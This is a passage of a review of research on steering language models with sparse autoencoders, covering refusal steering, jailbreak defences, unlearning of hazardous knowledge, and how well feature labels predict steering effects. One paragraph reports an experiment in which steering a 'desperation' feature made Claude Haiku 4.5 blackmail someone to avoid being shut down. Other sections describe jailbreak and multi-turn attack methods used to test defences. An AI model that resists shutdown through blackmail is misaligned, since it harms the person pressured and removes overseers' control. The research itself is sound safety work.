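In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small open model from Microsoft, refuse harmful requests more reliably. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the model's sixth layer and gave the model a single harmful request, which it refused. Fifty-two features were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. The researchers clamped these features to 12, one at a time, and counted refusals on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a set of safe and unsafe requests that includes many unsafe ones framed as fiction or research. They kept the feature that raised refusals of unsafe prompts the most.

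The table gives their main results in per cent. The first two columns come from WildGuard. In the multi-turn attacks, another language model leads the conversation from innocent questions towards a harmful request in up to ten turns.

| Condition | Refuses unsafe | Refuses safe | MMLU | GSM8K | Multi-turn attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 58 | 6 | 69 | 83 | 56 |
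| Safety prompt | 70 | 18 | 68 | 84 | 29 |
| Feature at 10 | 91 | 41 | 59 | 70 | 43 |
| Feature at 12 | 96 | 68 | 36 | 36 | 33 |
| Feature at 12, flagged prompts only | 86 | 9 | 66 | 85 | not reported |

Clamping the feature to 12 made the model refuse nearly all unsafe prompts. It also cut the success rate from 91 to 10 per cent for PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting a request until it works. But the model also refused two thirds of safe prompts, and its benchmark scores fell by about half.

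The benchmark losses are more puzzling, because the steered model did not refuse any of the benchmark questions. It answered more of them wrongly, and on MMLU it chose option C far more often than before. To test whether the losses were specific to safety-related features, O'Brien and colleagues amplified a feature for Western philosophy in the same way. This sometimes caused even greater losses, and the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. So the damage seems to come from holding a feature at a high value, whatever the feature is about.

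The choice of feature also made the trade-off look worse than necessary. A second feature from the same search raised refusals of unsafe prompts to 84 per cent, while the model refused only 18 per cent of safe ones. O'Brien and colleagues preferred the first because it was more aggressive. When they clamped both features to a low value of 4, the success rate of one automated attack fell from 54 to 13 per cent. The model's score dropped 3 points on MMLU and did not drop on GSM8K.

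Gentle steering worked fairly well on Llama 3.1 8B too. Clamping one feature to 1.5 raised refusals of unsafe prompts from 60 to 73 per cent and refusals of safe ones from 3 to 7 per cent. The MMLU score fell 2 points and the GSM8K score rose slightly. But the margin for error was small, since raising the clamp from 2.5 to 3 cut the GSM8K score from 61 to 7 per cent.

In the last row of the table, O'Brien and colleagues clamped the feature only when a separate classifier flagged the prompt as unsafe. This avoided most of the unwanted side effects. But a developer with such a classifier could simply refuse every prompt it flags, and the researchers did not test whether clamping the feature improves on that rule. They suggest steering the model on borderline prompts, where the classifier has low confidence, which might be a better use of steering.

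The last column of the table is too unreliable to show whether the feature or the prompt protects better against multi-turn attacks. It gives a 29 per cent success rate for attacks on the model with the safety prompt, but elsewhere in the study the rate is 71 per cent with what appears to be the same prompt. O'Brien and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the difficulty of using a language model as the judge.

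### A jailbreak defence built from many features

Changing a single feature may be too crude a way to control refusal. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* that earlier attempts did badly partly because they steered with only a handful of features and relied on the features' labels. Their method, CC-Delta, ignores the labels and often needs tens or hundreds of features.

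CC-Delta compares the same harmful request alone and inside a jailbreak, such as a long instruction to play a character who has no rules. The request's words are identical in both settings, so any change in the features on those words comes from the surrounding text. For each feature *i*, the researchers average its strength over the request's words in each setting and subtract the jailbreak average from the average for the request alone. The mean of this difference over all pairs is Δᵢ. They discard features that change in more than 95 per cent of the pairs, since these probably reflect formatting, and use a statistical test to keep those that shift consistently in one direction. From these, they select the features with the largest shifts relative to their spread.

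While the model runs, CC-Delta moves the selected features back towards the values they had without the jailbreak:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha \sum_{i \in S} \Delta_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here *S* is the set of selected features, **d**ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, and α sets the strength. Everything in the sum is fixed in advance, so the sum is a single vector. A developer needs the SAE only to find this vector. Adding it directly, without running the SAE, takes between a thirteenth and a twenty-ninth of the time. Comparing CC-Delta with ordinary steering therefore compares two ways of finding a direction.

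Assogba and colleagues selected the features using 2,020 pairs from five jailbreaks and tested the defence against thirteen jailbreaks on four open models. The safety score in the next table runs from 0 to 100, and a higher score means that jailbreaks got less harmful help from the model. For CC-Delta and ordinary steering, the table shows the best score achieved while general knowledge, instruction following and fluency each fell by no more than 10 points. The reminder is a prompt that tells the model to be responsible, and the filter is OpenAI's moderation service, which checks the user's prompt.

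| Model | No defence | CC-Delta | Ordinary steering | Reminder | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54 | 63 | 60 | 60 | 82 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56 | 71 | 70 | 64 | 84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68 | 74 | 67 | 77 | 83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53 | 70 | 57 | 64 | 79 |

CC-Delta beat ordinary steering on all four models, narrowly on the two Gemma models and clearly on the other two. Part of the gap on Llama may come from the settings the researchers tried. The effect of ordinary steering changed abruptly from one strength to the next, so testing strengths in between might have found a better compromise. The reminder did better than CC-Delta on Llama, with almost no downside.

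The filter had the highest score on every model. But Assogba and colleagues used the undefended model's usefulness results for the filter, so they did not account for harmless requests that the filter would block. They also tested fine-tuning a model to behave safely while its activations are disturbed. On Qwen, this method scored 80 and reduced no measure of usefulness by more than 4 points, which is better than CC-Delta on both safety and usefulness. On the other three models it was safer still, but it cut instruction following by 21 to 67 points.

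CC-Delta's lead over ordinary steering was larger against PAIR, an attack that adapts to its target model and was not used to choose the features. With a permitted loss of 10 points, CC-Delta raised Llama's safety score under PAIR from 17 to 32, while ordinary steering raised it to 18. With a permitted loss of 25 points, CC-Delta reached 67 and ordinary steering stayed at 18. A developer might not accept a 25-point loss, most of which is in instruction following. Over-refusal was less of a problem. As the defence grew stronger, instruction following fell faster than willingness to answer about 16,000 harmless requests chosen to provoke refusals.

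The SAE does seem to help. When Assogba and colleagues applied the same comparison of identical words to raw activations, the resulting vector did not improve safety.

It is unclear whether the features are interpretable in any useful sense. The labels of the 25 highest-ranked features on Llama include musicians, health-conscious drinks and parts of the programming language Java. Only a few, such as the top one for freedom of speech and assembly, are obviously connected with harmful requests. All 25 were weaker inside a jailbreak than outside it, and 19 were never active inside one. This suggests that jailbreaks often work by suppressing features that a plain harmful request would activate. Developers still cannot tell from this what the features represent, or what else might change when they restore them.

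### Clamping features to suppress hazardous knowledge

Refusal only affects whether a model shares its knowledge, whereas *unlearning* aims to remove the knowledge and leave the rest of the model intact. Researchers usually measure unlearning with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Each question has four options, so a model without the relevant knowledge should score about 25 per cent by guessing.

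In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) made an early attempt to remove knowledge from two Gemma models by changing SAE features. They counted only questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the options, which rules out most lucky guesses. They first took a feature that responds to text about evolution and natural selection, and tested how changing it affected the model's answer to a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Ablating the feature had no effect, and the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 99 per cent. They then clamped the feature to negative values wherever it was active. At around −20, the model gave a wrong answer with the same confidence, while its predictions on ordinary text hardly changed.

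SAE features are never negative in normal use, so clamping one to −20 does more than remove the concept. It probably pushes the activation to values that seldom occur in the model, and the wrong answer could come from that disturbance rather than from missing knowledge.

Farrell and colleagues tested this possibility. They used the biology features to determine when to intervene, as before, but pushed along the directions of random features. On Gemma 2 2B, this suppressed much less knowledge and did more damage to ordinary text. On the older Gemma 2B, random directions worked as well as those of the biology features. In that model, the biology features apparently served to detect biology text, and many other large pushes would also have suppressed the knowledge.

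Farrell and colleagues found that clamping ten or more features together suppressed about as much knowledge as RMU, a fine-tuning method that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. Clamping did less damage than RMU to the model's predictions on ordinary text but more to its answers on unrelated multiple-choice questions. They concluded that either the SAEs or the interventions would have to improve before the method could compete.

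The next methods were more selective about when to intervene. In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) intervened only when one of ten chosen features rose above a small threshold, and then clamped a different feature, whose label related to refusal, to −500. The model's score on the WMDP biology questions fell from 59 to 27 per cent, close to chance, and its score on a selection of MMLU questions fell from 57 to 54. RMU lowered the biology score to about 32 per cent with no loss on MMLU. Khoriaty and colleagues rate their method slightly higher than RMU on a combined measure in which the extra forgetting outweighs the lost ability. A developer who cared more about the model's performance for ordinary users would choose RMU.

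Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, look at the whole prompt before they change anything. They pick a small set of features that are much more active on papers about bioweapons than on Wikipedia text. For a prompt of *T* tokens, they compute the share of tokens on which at least one of these features is active:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[\text{a chosen feature is active on token } t]$$

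If a prompt has 40 tokens and the chosen features are active on 12 of them, ρ is 0.3. The threshold is the value of ρ that 95 per cent of the Wikipedia passages stay below. When ρ exceeds the threshold, the method clamps all the chosen features to a large negative number on every token. Otherwise, the model runs unchanged.

The researchers compared methods at settings that preserved at least 99 per cent of the model's MMLU score. On questions that Gemma 2 2B had always answered correctly, their method lowered the biology score to 30 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for RMU and 59 per cent for the method of Farrell and colleagues. The check on the prompt accounted for much of the improvement. Without it, strong clamping still suppressed the hazardous knowledge but also lowered the MMLU score.

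But their test for side effects has an important gap because it left out the harmless subject closest to the hazardous one, where the check is most likely to be triggered by mistake. In the biology experiment, the MMLU questions covered history, geography, computer science and human ageing. In the cybersecurity experiment, the researchers replaced computer science with biology. The method may have suppressed biology in general. Consistent with this, Muhamed and colleagues also outperformed RMU in another experiment using 20 features they chose just by searching the labels for "biology".

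Results were more encouraging in another test, which used closely related material. Muhamed and colleagues trained Gemma on the Harry Potter books and then tried to suppress what it had learned from them. The model's score on questions about the books fell from 34 to 2 per cent, while its score on material from a fan encyclopedia about the same stories rose from 35 to 37 per cent. A similar test on biology would show whether the method can separate dangerous knowledge from harmless knowledge.

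Interventions of this type can work without clamping anything. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects activations away from the targeted knowledge. The paper reports that the method lowered Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score from 43 to 26 per cent and its MMLU score by only 1 point.

### Test conditions that favour the interventions

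Several of these studies reported results on the same data they used to choose their features or settings, which probably made the methods look more effective than they are. O'Brien and colleagues took the 250 prompts for their feature search from WildGuard's test set. Muhamed and colleagues reported the setting with the lowest hazard score among those that preserved MMLU performance. Results on attacks that were not used to make these choices, such as PAIR in the CC-Delta study, are stronger evidence.

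The attackers were also weaker than real ones might be. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' tests, a program searched for text strings that would defeat the model's safeguards, but with the steering switched off. An attacker who could run the search against the steered model might find strings that still work. Khoriaty and colleagues tried a similar attack on their clamped model and on the RMU model, and got only gibberish from both. Other researchers had already shown that established unlearning methods fail under enough attack, so Khoriaty and colleagues concluded that their own attack was too weak to settle the question.

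Apart from Claude 3 Sonnet, the models in these experiments are small and anyone can download them. Anthropic has continued to study its newer models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 to explain why language models sometimes appear to react emotionally. They found internal representations of emotion concepts and explored how these relate to alignment, or whether the model acts as its developers intend. Emotion is a less obvious target for a safety measure than refusal or hazardous knowledge, and someone searching a dictionary of features for dangerous topics could easily miss it.

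Finally, an intervention on activations protects a model only while the developer controls how it runs. The hazardous knowledge remains in the weights, and anyone with a copy of them can leave the intervention out. Muhamed and colleagues considered a narrower threat, an attacker who can fine-tune the model through a company's service but can't switch off the clamping. They fine-tuned the model on the hazardous test questions and then applied clamping. Clamping alone gave protection that slowly wore away with more training, but when they added clamping to a model that had been through RMU before the fine-tuning, it stayed near chance for all ten passes through the questions. *CRISP* (2025) describes a way to build the change into the weights. It uses an SAE to find features that are more active on the unwanted material than on other text, then trains the weights to suppress them.

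## Whether a feature's meaning predicts what changing it does

A feature's label may not predict what changing the feature does, as with the gender-bias feature that shifted Claude 3 Sonnet's answers about age. Researchers usually label a feature from the texts that activate it, but other factors determine the effect of changing it. Several studies since 2025 have measured how well labels predict that effect, and some have found better ways to choose which feature to change.

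### When a feature is active and what it adds

Each SAE feature has an encoder direction **w**ᵢ, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder direction **d**ᵢ, which determines what it adds to the activation. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) calls these operations reading from the residual stream and writing to it.

A label taken from activating texts reflects **w**ᵢ, but steering adds a multiple of **d**ᵢ. Let *F* be some output of interest, such as the log-probability that the model begins its answer with a refusal. A small push of size α changes it by about

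$$F(\mathbf{x}+\alpha\mathbf{d}_i)-F(\mathbf{x})\approx\alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\nabla F(\mathbf{x})$$

The gradient ∇*F*(**x**) lists how fast *F* changes as each number in the activation increases. The encoder's direction doesn't appear in the formula. Two features with the same encoder direction and constant would be active on the same texts and so get the same label, but steering with them could have opposite effects.

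In practice, training keeps the two directions related, because a feature that is active on text about bridges has to help reconstruct the activations for that text. Liu and Deng found that the two directions were closely aligned in SAEs for Gemma 2. But even if they were perfectly aligned, the label would not reliably predict the effect of changing the feature. The decoder is trained to reconstruct the activation, while the gradient depends on how later layers use it, and much of the activation may go unused.

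How well a feature's meaning predicts its effect also depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, Liu and Deng found many early-layer features that responded to a recognisable group of input tokens, but almost none that promoted a recognisable group of output tokens. In the late layers, the pattern reversed. In Gemma 2, only about a quarter of features promoted a recognisable group of output tokens. Some of the others may change which earlier tokens the next layer attends to, an effect that is hard to describe in a word or two.

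Labels for safety-relevant features usually come from activations alone. In a Qwen model, *Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) labeled 1,758 features related to pornography, politics, violence and terror. A language model wrote the labels from activations, and another step scored each label by using it to predict where the feature would be active in other text. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations was between 0.29 and 0.38, depending on the SAE. Even a label with a perfect score might not predict what changing the feature does.

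### A toy model with known concepts

Nobody has a list of a real model's true concepts to compare its features with. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, made such a list for a tiny network by training it on 32 artificial concepts. The network had only eight dimensions and stored 22 of the concepts. Bal then trained SAEs on the network's activations and matched each stored concept with the feature whose decoder direction was closest.

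In a good SAE, 2 of the 22 matched features were never active when their concept was present, so ablating them did nothing. In a deliberately poor SAE, the same was true of 17 of the 22, or 77 per cent. Bal's abstract describes these as 77 per cent of the features that met the usual standard for a match, but few of the poor SAE's matches met it. In a later run, ablation had no effect for 3 of the 18 features that met the standard.

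The network had stored some concepts as opposite directions along one line, as in Elhage and colleagues' experiment, which explains the inert features in the good SAE. The SAE learned one feature for the whole line. A feature's strength can't be negative, so that feature was active for one concept and never for its opposite. Subtracting the feature's direction still increased the opposite concept's output, in one case by 310 times the average change in the other outputs. The feature would therefore have been very good for steering the opposite concept, even though it was useless for detecting it.

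Neither rate transfers to real models. The artificial concepts occurred independently of one another, and the network had very little space to represent them, which encourages opposite pairs. In a real model, researchers have to estimate a concept's direction from example texts, so a poor match may just reflect a poor estimate. Bal tried this with 83 concepts in GPT-2 small. Only 7 had a reasonably close match in a published SAE, even by a more lenient standard, which is too few to estimate a rate. One of those 7 features was never active on its concept.

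### How well labels and activations predict steering

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave features in two Gemma 2 models separate scores for input and output. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its decoder direction promotes most. The *input score* is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear on this list. For the *output score*, they amplified the feature while the model continued the phrase "In my experience," and computed

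$$P=\left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

*p* is the probability of the listed token that the model ranks highest, *r* is that token's rank, and |*V*| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is how much amplifying the feature increases *P*.

A layer-8 feature that was active on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Moderate steering with it had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A layer-22 feature had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. None of the tokens that most strongly activated this feature were on its list of hair-related words, so a label based on those tokens might not have mentioned hair.

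Among 6,800 randomly chosen features, few scored highly on both measures. High input scores were typical of early layers, while high output scores were typical of late layers. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9, the average number of listed tokens in a short steered text rose from about 0.5 to between 1.1 and 1.4. Some of this increase follows from the design of the test, which uses the same list of tokens as the output score.

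A second test avoided this overlap by using AxBench, a steering benchmark in which a language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, fluency and how well it follows the instruction. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. However, the benchmark pairs each concept with one feature, so removing a feature also removed its concept from the average. The gain shows that the output score can identify features that steer badly, but a developer who needs to steer a particular concept may still not find a feature that works.

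Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared whole dictionaries. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They gave each SAE a steering score like the one in AxBench and an interpretability score based on how well a language model could use labels to predict when features would be active. In about 65 per cent of pairs of SAEs, the one with the higher interpretability score also had the higher steering score. This corresponds to a Kendall's τ of 0.30, where 1 means that the two scores rank every pair the same way, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that they rank every pair in opposite ways.

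The link was strongest (0.54) among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token. It was indistinguishable from zero among SAEs with several hundred active features. These results are averages over dictionaries, so they can't show whether features with better labels are also better for steering within a single dictionary.

Wang and colleagues also tried choosing features by how much amplifying them changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. The table gives the average steering scores, out of 2.

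| Model | No selection | Selected by output score | Selected by change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Both methods helped, although the scores stayed low. For the confidence method, the researchers evaluated several subsets of features and kept the best for each SAE, which probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is. They also report that an SAE's interpretability was unrelated to its percentage gain from selection (τ = −0.07), and conclude that interpretability may not matter for the features that steer best. That conclusion goes too far, because a percentage gain depends heavily on the starting score. An SAE that already steered well could gain little and still have the best features.

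In *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents, including Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, each searched a dictionary of 131,072 Gemma features for the one that best represented a given concept, such as Portuguese text or job adverts. The agents could write their own test texts and see which features were active on them. Tan and colleagues then tested the chosen features on separate texts and by using them to steer Gemma.

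| | Best agent | Expert's features |
|---|---|---|
| Separating the concept from similar texts (maximum 100) | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Steering (maximum 100) | 31.5 | 57.8 |

A separation score of 93 means the feature was more active on a text with the concept than on one without it in about 96 per cent of comparisons. The steering score measures how much more of the concept appeared in the model's answers when the feature was steered than with no steering or an equally large push in a random direction, whichever produced more of the concept. The best agent's features separated texts almost as well as the expert's, but steering with them had little more than half the effect.

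The agents could not try steering during the search, so they had to choose features from activations alone. Some of the expert's features came from public steering demonstrations, where someone had presumably already seen them work. Tan and colleagues present the gap between the agents and the expert as one of ability, but it may therefore be due as much to the evidence available to the agents as to how well they used it.

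How strongly a feature activated was also a poor predictor of how well it steered the model. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol chose a feature that was only weakly active on Portuguese text. That feature scored 89 for steering, slightly more than the expert's much more active feature.

### What activations leave undetermined

More careful statistics on activations may not solve the problem. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that activations and outputs from ordinary prompts don't generally determine what an intervention will do.

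Their argument is easiest to picture if all the observed activations lie on a flat sheet within the larger space. Let **x**₁ be one of those activations and **z** any direction at right angles to the sheet. Now define a second function,

$$G(\mathbf{x})=F(\mathbf{x})+\mathbf{z}\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}_1)$$

On the sheet, the added term is zero, so *F* and *G* give the same output for every observed prompt. But steering by α**d** changes *G* by α**z**·**d** more than it changes *F*. If **d** points even slightly off the sheet, we can choose **z** to make this difference any size, positive or negative. The observations are therefore consistent with any steering effect, including one with the opposite sign. The argument is strongest for small sets of examples, because more varied prompts would fill more of the space. In Guo and colleagues' groups of at most eleven prompts, nearly all of a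 typical steering direction lay off the sheet.

A developer who has the model can compute the gradient instead of inferring the effect from examples. This takes one backward pass per prompt, as in training. Guo and colleagues tested this method on four combinations of model and SAE. When ablating a single feature changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91 to 97 per cent of cases. A linear probe was right in only 17 to 35 per cent. The probe probably scored below 50 per cent in part because it used only the last token, so it predicted no change for features active only on earlier tokens.

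In one example, Gemma 2 9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that an activation-based method ranked first barely changed that probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though that ablation changed the activations only a quarter as much. The gradient closely predicted both results. Guo and colleagues chose this example after the main analysis, so it is only an illustration.

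The gradient is limited as a safety check because it is most accurate for small changes, and the interventions on refusal and hazardous knowledge often used large ones. To use it, a developer must also express the output as a number, which is easy for the probability of one word but hard for honesty over a long conversation.

Another approach is to look at what a feature feeds into. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, describe two features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE whose features can add to several later layers. Both were active on the word "green" and promoted words for green. When the model was asked about the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second left the answer unchanged. The second feature mostly fed into later features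 for the numerical colour codes used in web pages. When the model was asked for the code for green, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely each was to change the answer. They scored the rankings from 0 (the right feature always came first) to 1 (it always came last), so guessing would score 0.5 on average.

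| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Most activating texts | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and the later features it feeds into | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Given only the texts that activated each feature most, which are the usual basis for a label, Opus did little better than chance. The researchers had picked groups of features that looked alike, so labels would probably help more with an ordinary set of candidates. But a safety researcher may well face a similar set, because a large dictionary can contain many features for deception or for errors in code. The test used only ten groups, and Anthropic published the work as a preliminary result.

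Goel and colleagues also applied the method to a test in which a model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the test and refuses. Among several features for desperation, only one fed into later features for acting on desperation, while the others fed into features for discussing it. Steering with that one made the model blackmail, and steering with the others had no effect. Like the early demonstrations on Claude 3 Sonnet, this experiment induced a fault, so it doesn't show whether suppressing the feature would prevent blackmail in a model prone to it.

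### Predicting strength and side effects

Some properties of a feature's decoder direction can be computed without running the model, including how close it lies to other directions in the dictionary. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, measured how strongly they had to steer with each of several hundred refusal-related features to raise refusals by 10 percentage points. Features whose directions were crowded by many others generally needed less steering. In Gemma 2 9B, the rank correlation between crowding and the required strength was −0.55 at one layer, but in Llama 3.1 8B it was never stronger than −0.27.

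Khan and colleagues suggest that steering with a crowded feature also pushes its neighbours, which adds to the effect if those neighbours promote refusal too. This could also cause side effects, which Khan and colleagues did not measure. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, found some evidence of this in GPT-2 small, where steering with crowded features disturbed more of the features in a later layer. A developer who picked the features that were easiest to steer might therefore pick ones with wider side effects.

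Duan tried to predict such disturbances in advance. For 300 features in each of four models, Duan recorded simple properties, such as crowding and how often the feature is active, and then steered with the feature. Duan measured whether the effect on the next token was similar across contexts, and how many later features changed relative to the size of that effect. Duan then trained a simple statistical model on some of the features, used it to pick out others that it predicted would steer cleanly or messily, and compared the two groups on new text.

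In GPT-2 small, the features predicted to be clean were more consistent and disturbed fewer later features. In Pythia 70M they were only more consistent, and in Llama 3.1 8B they only disturbed fewer later features, by about a quarter. In Gemma 2 2B they reduced disturbance by 4 per cent. The most informative property for prediction also differed between models, so a developer would have to steer with a few hundred features of a new model before predicting the rest. Disturbing later features isn't necessarily harmful, and Duan used ordinary encyclopedia text and didn't test whether the model became less accurate or refused more harmless requests.

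### Choosing a feature in practice

A feature's label gives a developer a reason to try changing the feature. A good label probably describes the text that activates the feature, or at least the text that activates it strongly. But the developer can't infer from the label alone whether strengthening the feature will increase the behaviour, how large the effect will be or what else will change.

A feature has to be active when the concept is present if a developer plans to use it as an alarm or ablate it. Running the model on a few hundred varied examples of the concept is enough to reject a feature that never activates. A feature used for steering doesn't have to be active on the concept, as Bal's opposite pairs show, so a search for steering features shouldn't be limited to those that are.

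When choosing features for steering, a developer can compute the output score with one run of the model per feature and no labelled data. The score suits concepts that show up as particular words, but is less obviously suited to behaviour such as caution. If the developer can write the desired change as a number, the gradient is a more direct check. Looking at the later features that each candidate feeds into can help separate candidates that still look alike. These checks can cut thousands of candidates to a few dozen, few enough to steer with each one on held-out prompts and measure over-refusal and lost ability directly.

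## Comparisons with prompts, probes, neurons and other simpler methods

A feature that steers a model well may still not be worth using, because a developer can also detect or change a behaviour by writing a prompt, training a probe or fine-tuning the model, none of which requires an SAE. Comparing features with these baselines is the strictest test researchers can run routinely. To pass it, features have to give better results on a task that someone already wants done, so a good explanation or a striking demonstration isn't enough.

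Nobody knows a real model's true concepts, so researchers had mostly judged sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by indirect measures such as reconstruction error. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue that if SAEs help people understand models, they should also improve results on some practical task that is hard to fake. Such a task has a right answer that doesn't depend on any theory about features. They found only a few published cases where SAEs had helped in this way, each a detailed study of one example.

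### Probes for harmful intent

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put a lot of work into SAEs and had released a set for the Gemma 2 models. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from that team tested whether SAE features help detect harmful intent in users' prompts. A prompt counted as harmful if the user wanted help with something harmful, whether or not the model refused.

The natural baseline is a linear probe, which uses labelled examples to learn a weight for every number in the activation. It has an advantage over an SAE, which learns its features without labels and loses some information. But a probe with thousands of weights can also learn accidental differences in its training data, such as punctuation. A probe that uses only a few meaningful features has fewer ways to do this, so Smith and colleagues thought it might do better on new kinds of data.

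They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests from one public collection and harmless instructions from another. They put some of the harmful requests inside jailbreaks and also made harmless prompts that contained alarming text, for example by asking only for the number of words in a harmful request. The test on new data used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and harmless rewordings that did not appear in training.

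The linear probe was almost perfect on both familiar and new prompts. A probe on a single feature could not fit even the training examples. A probe on about 20 features fitted the training data and worked on similar prompts, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on new ones, where the researchers had hoped it would do better.

They then checked whether better SAEs would help. The public SAEs had not been trained on the model's own replies in conversations, so the researchers trained them further on chat data, which closed about half the gap. They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. This probe could use everything the SAE had kept but still did significantly worse on new prompts, so the SAE seems to discard some of the information that marks a request as harmful.

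Smith and colleagues offer two explanations and don't choose between them. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the probe is combining many concepts and the SAE is working as it should. Or the model may represent it as a single concept that the SAE failed to learn. A developer who needs a detector would choose the linear probe in either case.

The SAEs did help in one way. From the features that the small probes relied on, the researchers found that the harmful and harmless collections differed in formatting, such as whether prompts ended in brackets. They removed these differences before the comparison. That probably helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the formatting, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs.

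### Probes under four difficult conditions

Harmful intent might just be an unlucky choice of task. Kantamneni and colleagues tested 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They used activations from Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. They expected features to be most useful when ordinary probes struggle, so they created four difficult conditions:

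- *Little data*: between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- *Unbalanced data*: as few as 5 per cent of the examples have the property, or as many as 95 per cent.
- *Wrong labels*: the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels at random.
- *Changed inputs*: the test examples differ from the training examples, for instance because they are in another language or name cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

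The researchers measured how much SAE probes add to five ordinary methods. On each dataset, they tried every method in a collection, which they call a "quiver of arrows", chose the one that did best on validation examples, and only then scored it on test examples. They did this with the five ordinary methods, then again with SAE probes added, and compared the test scores. Training many SAE probes and reporting the best would have favoured SAEs, because the best of many scores is high partly by luck.

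With plenty of balanced data, the procedure selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. Adding a method can lower the average if the method scores well on the validation examples but worse than the alternatives on the test examples. When data was scarce or unbalanced, the procedure selected SAE probes on up to 40 datasets, but the average still didn't improve.

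The procedure doesn't suit the other two conditions, because validation examples with wrong labels, or without the change in inputs, would make the choice of method unreliable. For these conditions, the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with an ordinary linear probe, and the SAE probe did worse on average in both. The evidence on changed inputs is more limited than the rest because it comes from only eight datasets.

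### AxBench and steering

AxBench, the benchmark that Arad and colleagues used in their second test, gave a similar result for steering. Wu, Arora and colleagues published it in 2025. They tried to make two Gemma 2 models work a given concept into their answers, using 500 concepts taken from the labels of SAE features. This choice should have favoured SAEs, because each concept had a feature that supposedly represented it.

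Prompting did best, with an average score of about 0.9 out of 2, followed by several kinds of fine-tuning. Steering with the difference between average activations on texts with and without the concept scored a little over 0.2, and steering with the SAE feature scored a little under 0.2. SAEs also did poorly at detecting the concepts, while the difference between averages was among the best detection methods.

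AxBench tested one feature per concept and chose it by its label, which is a poor guide to how well a feature steers. When Arad and colleagues selected features by output score instead, the average score rose into the range of some fine-tuning methods, though partly because they dropped some concepts. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can even outperform simple baselines. AxBench's low SAE scores therefore show what a developer gets by choosing features by label, and they may be well below the best that SAEs can do. Prompting's strong results are harder to dismiss, because prompting needs neither an SAE nor a search for good features.

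### DeepMind's change of direction

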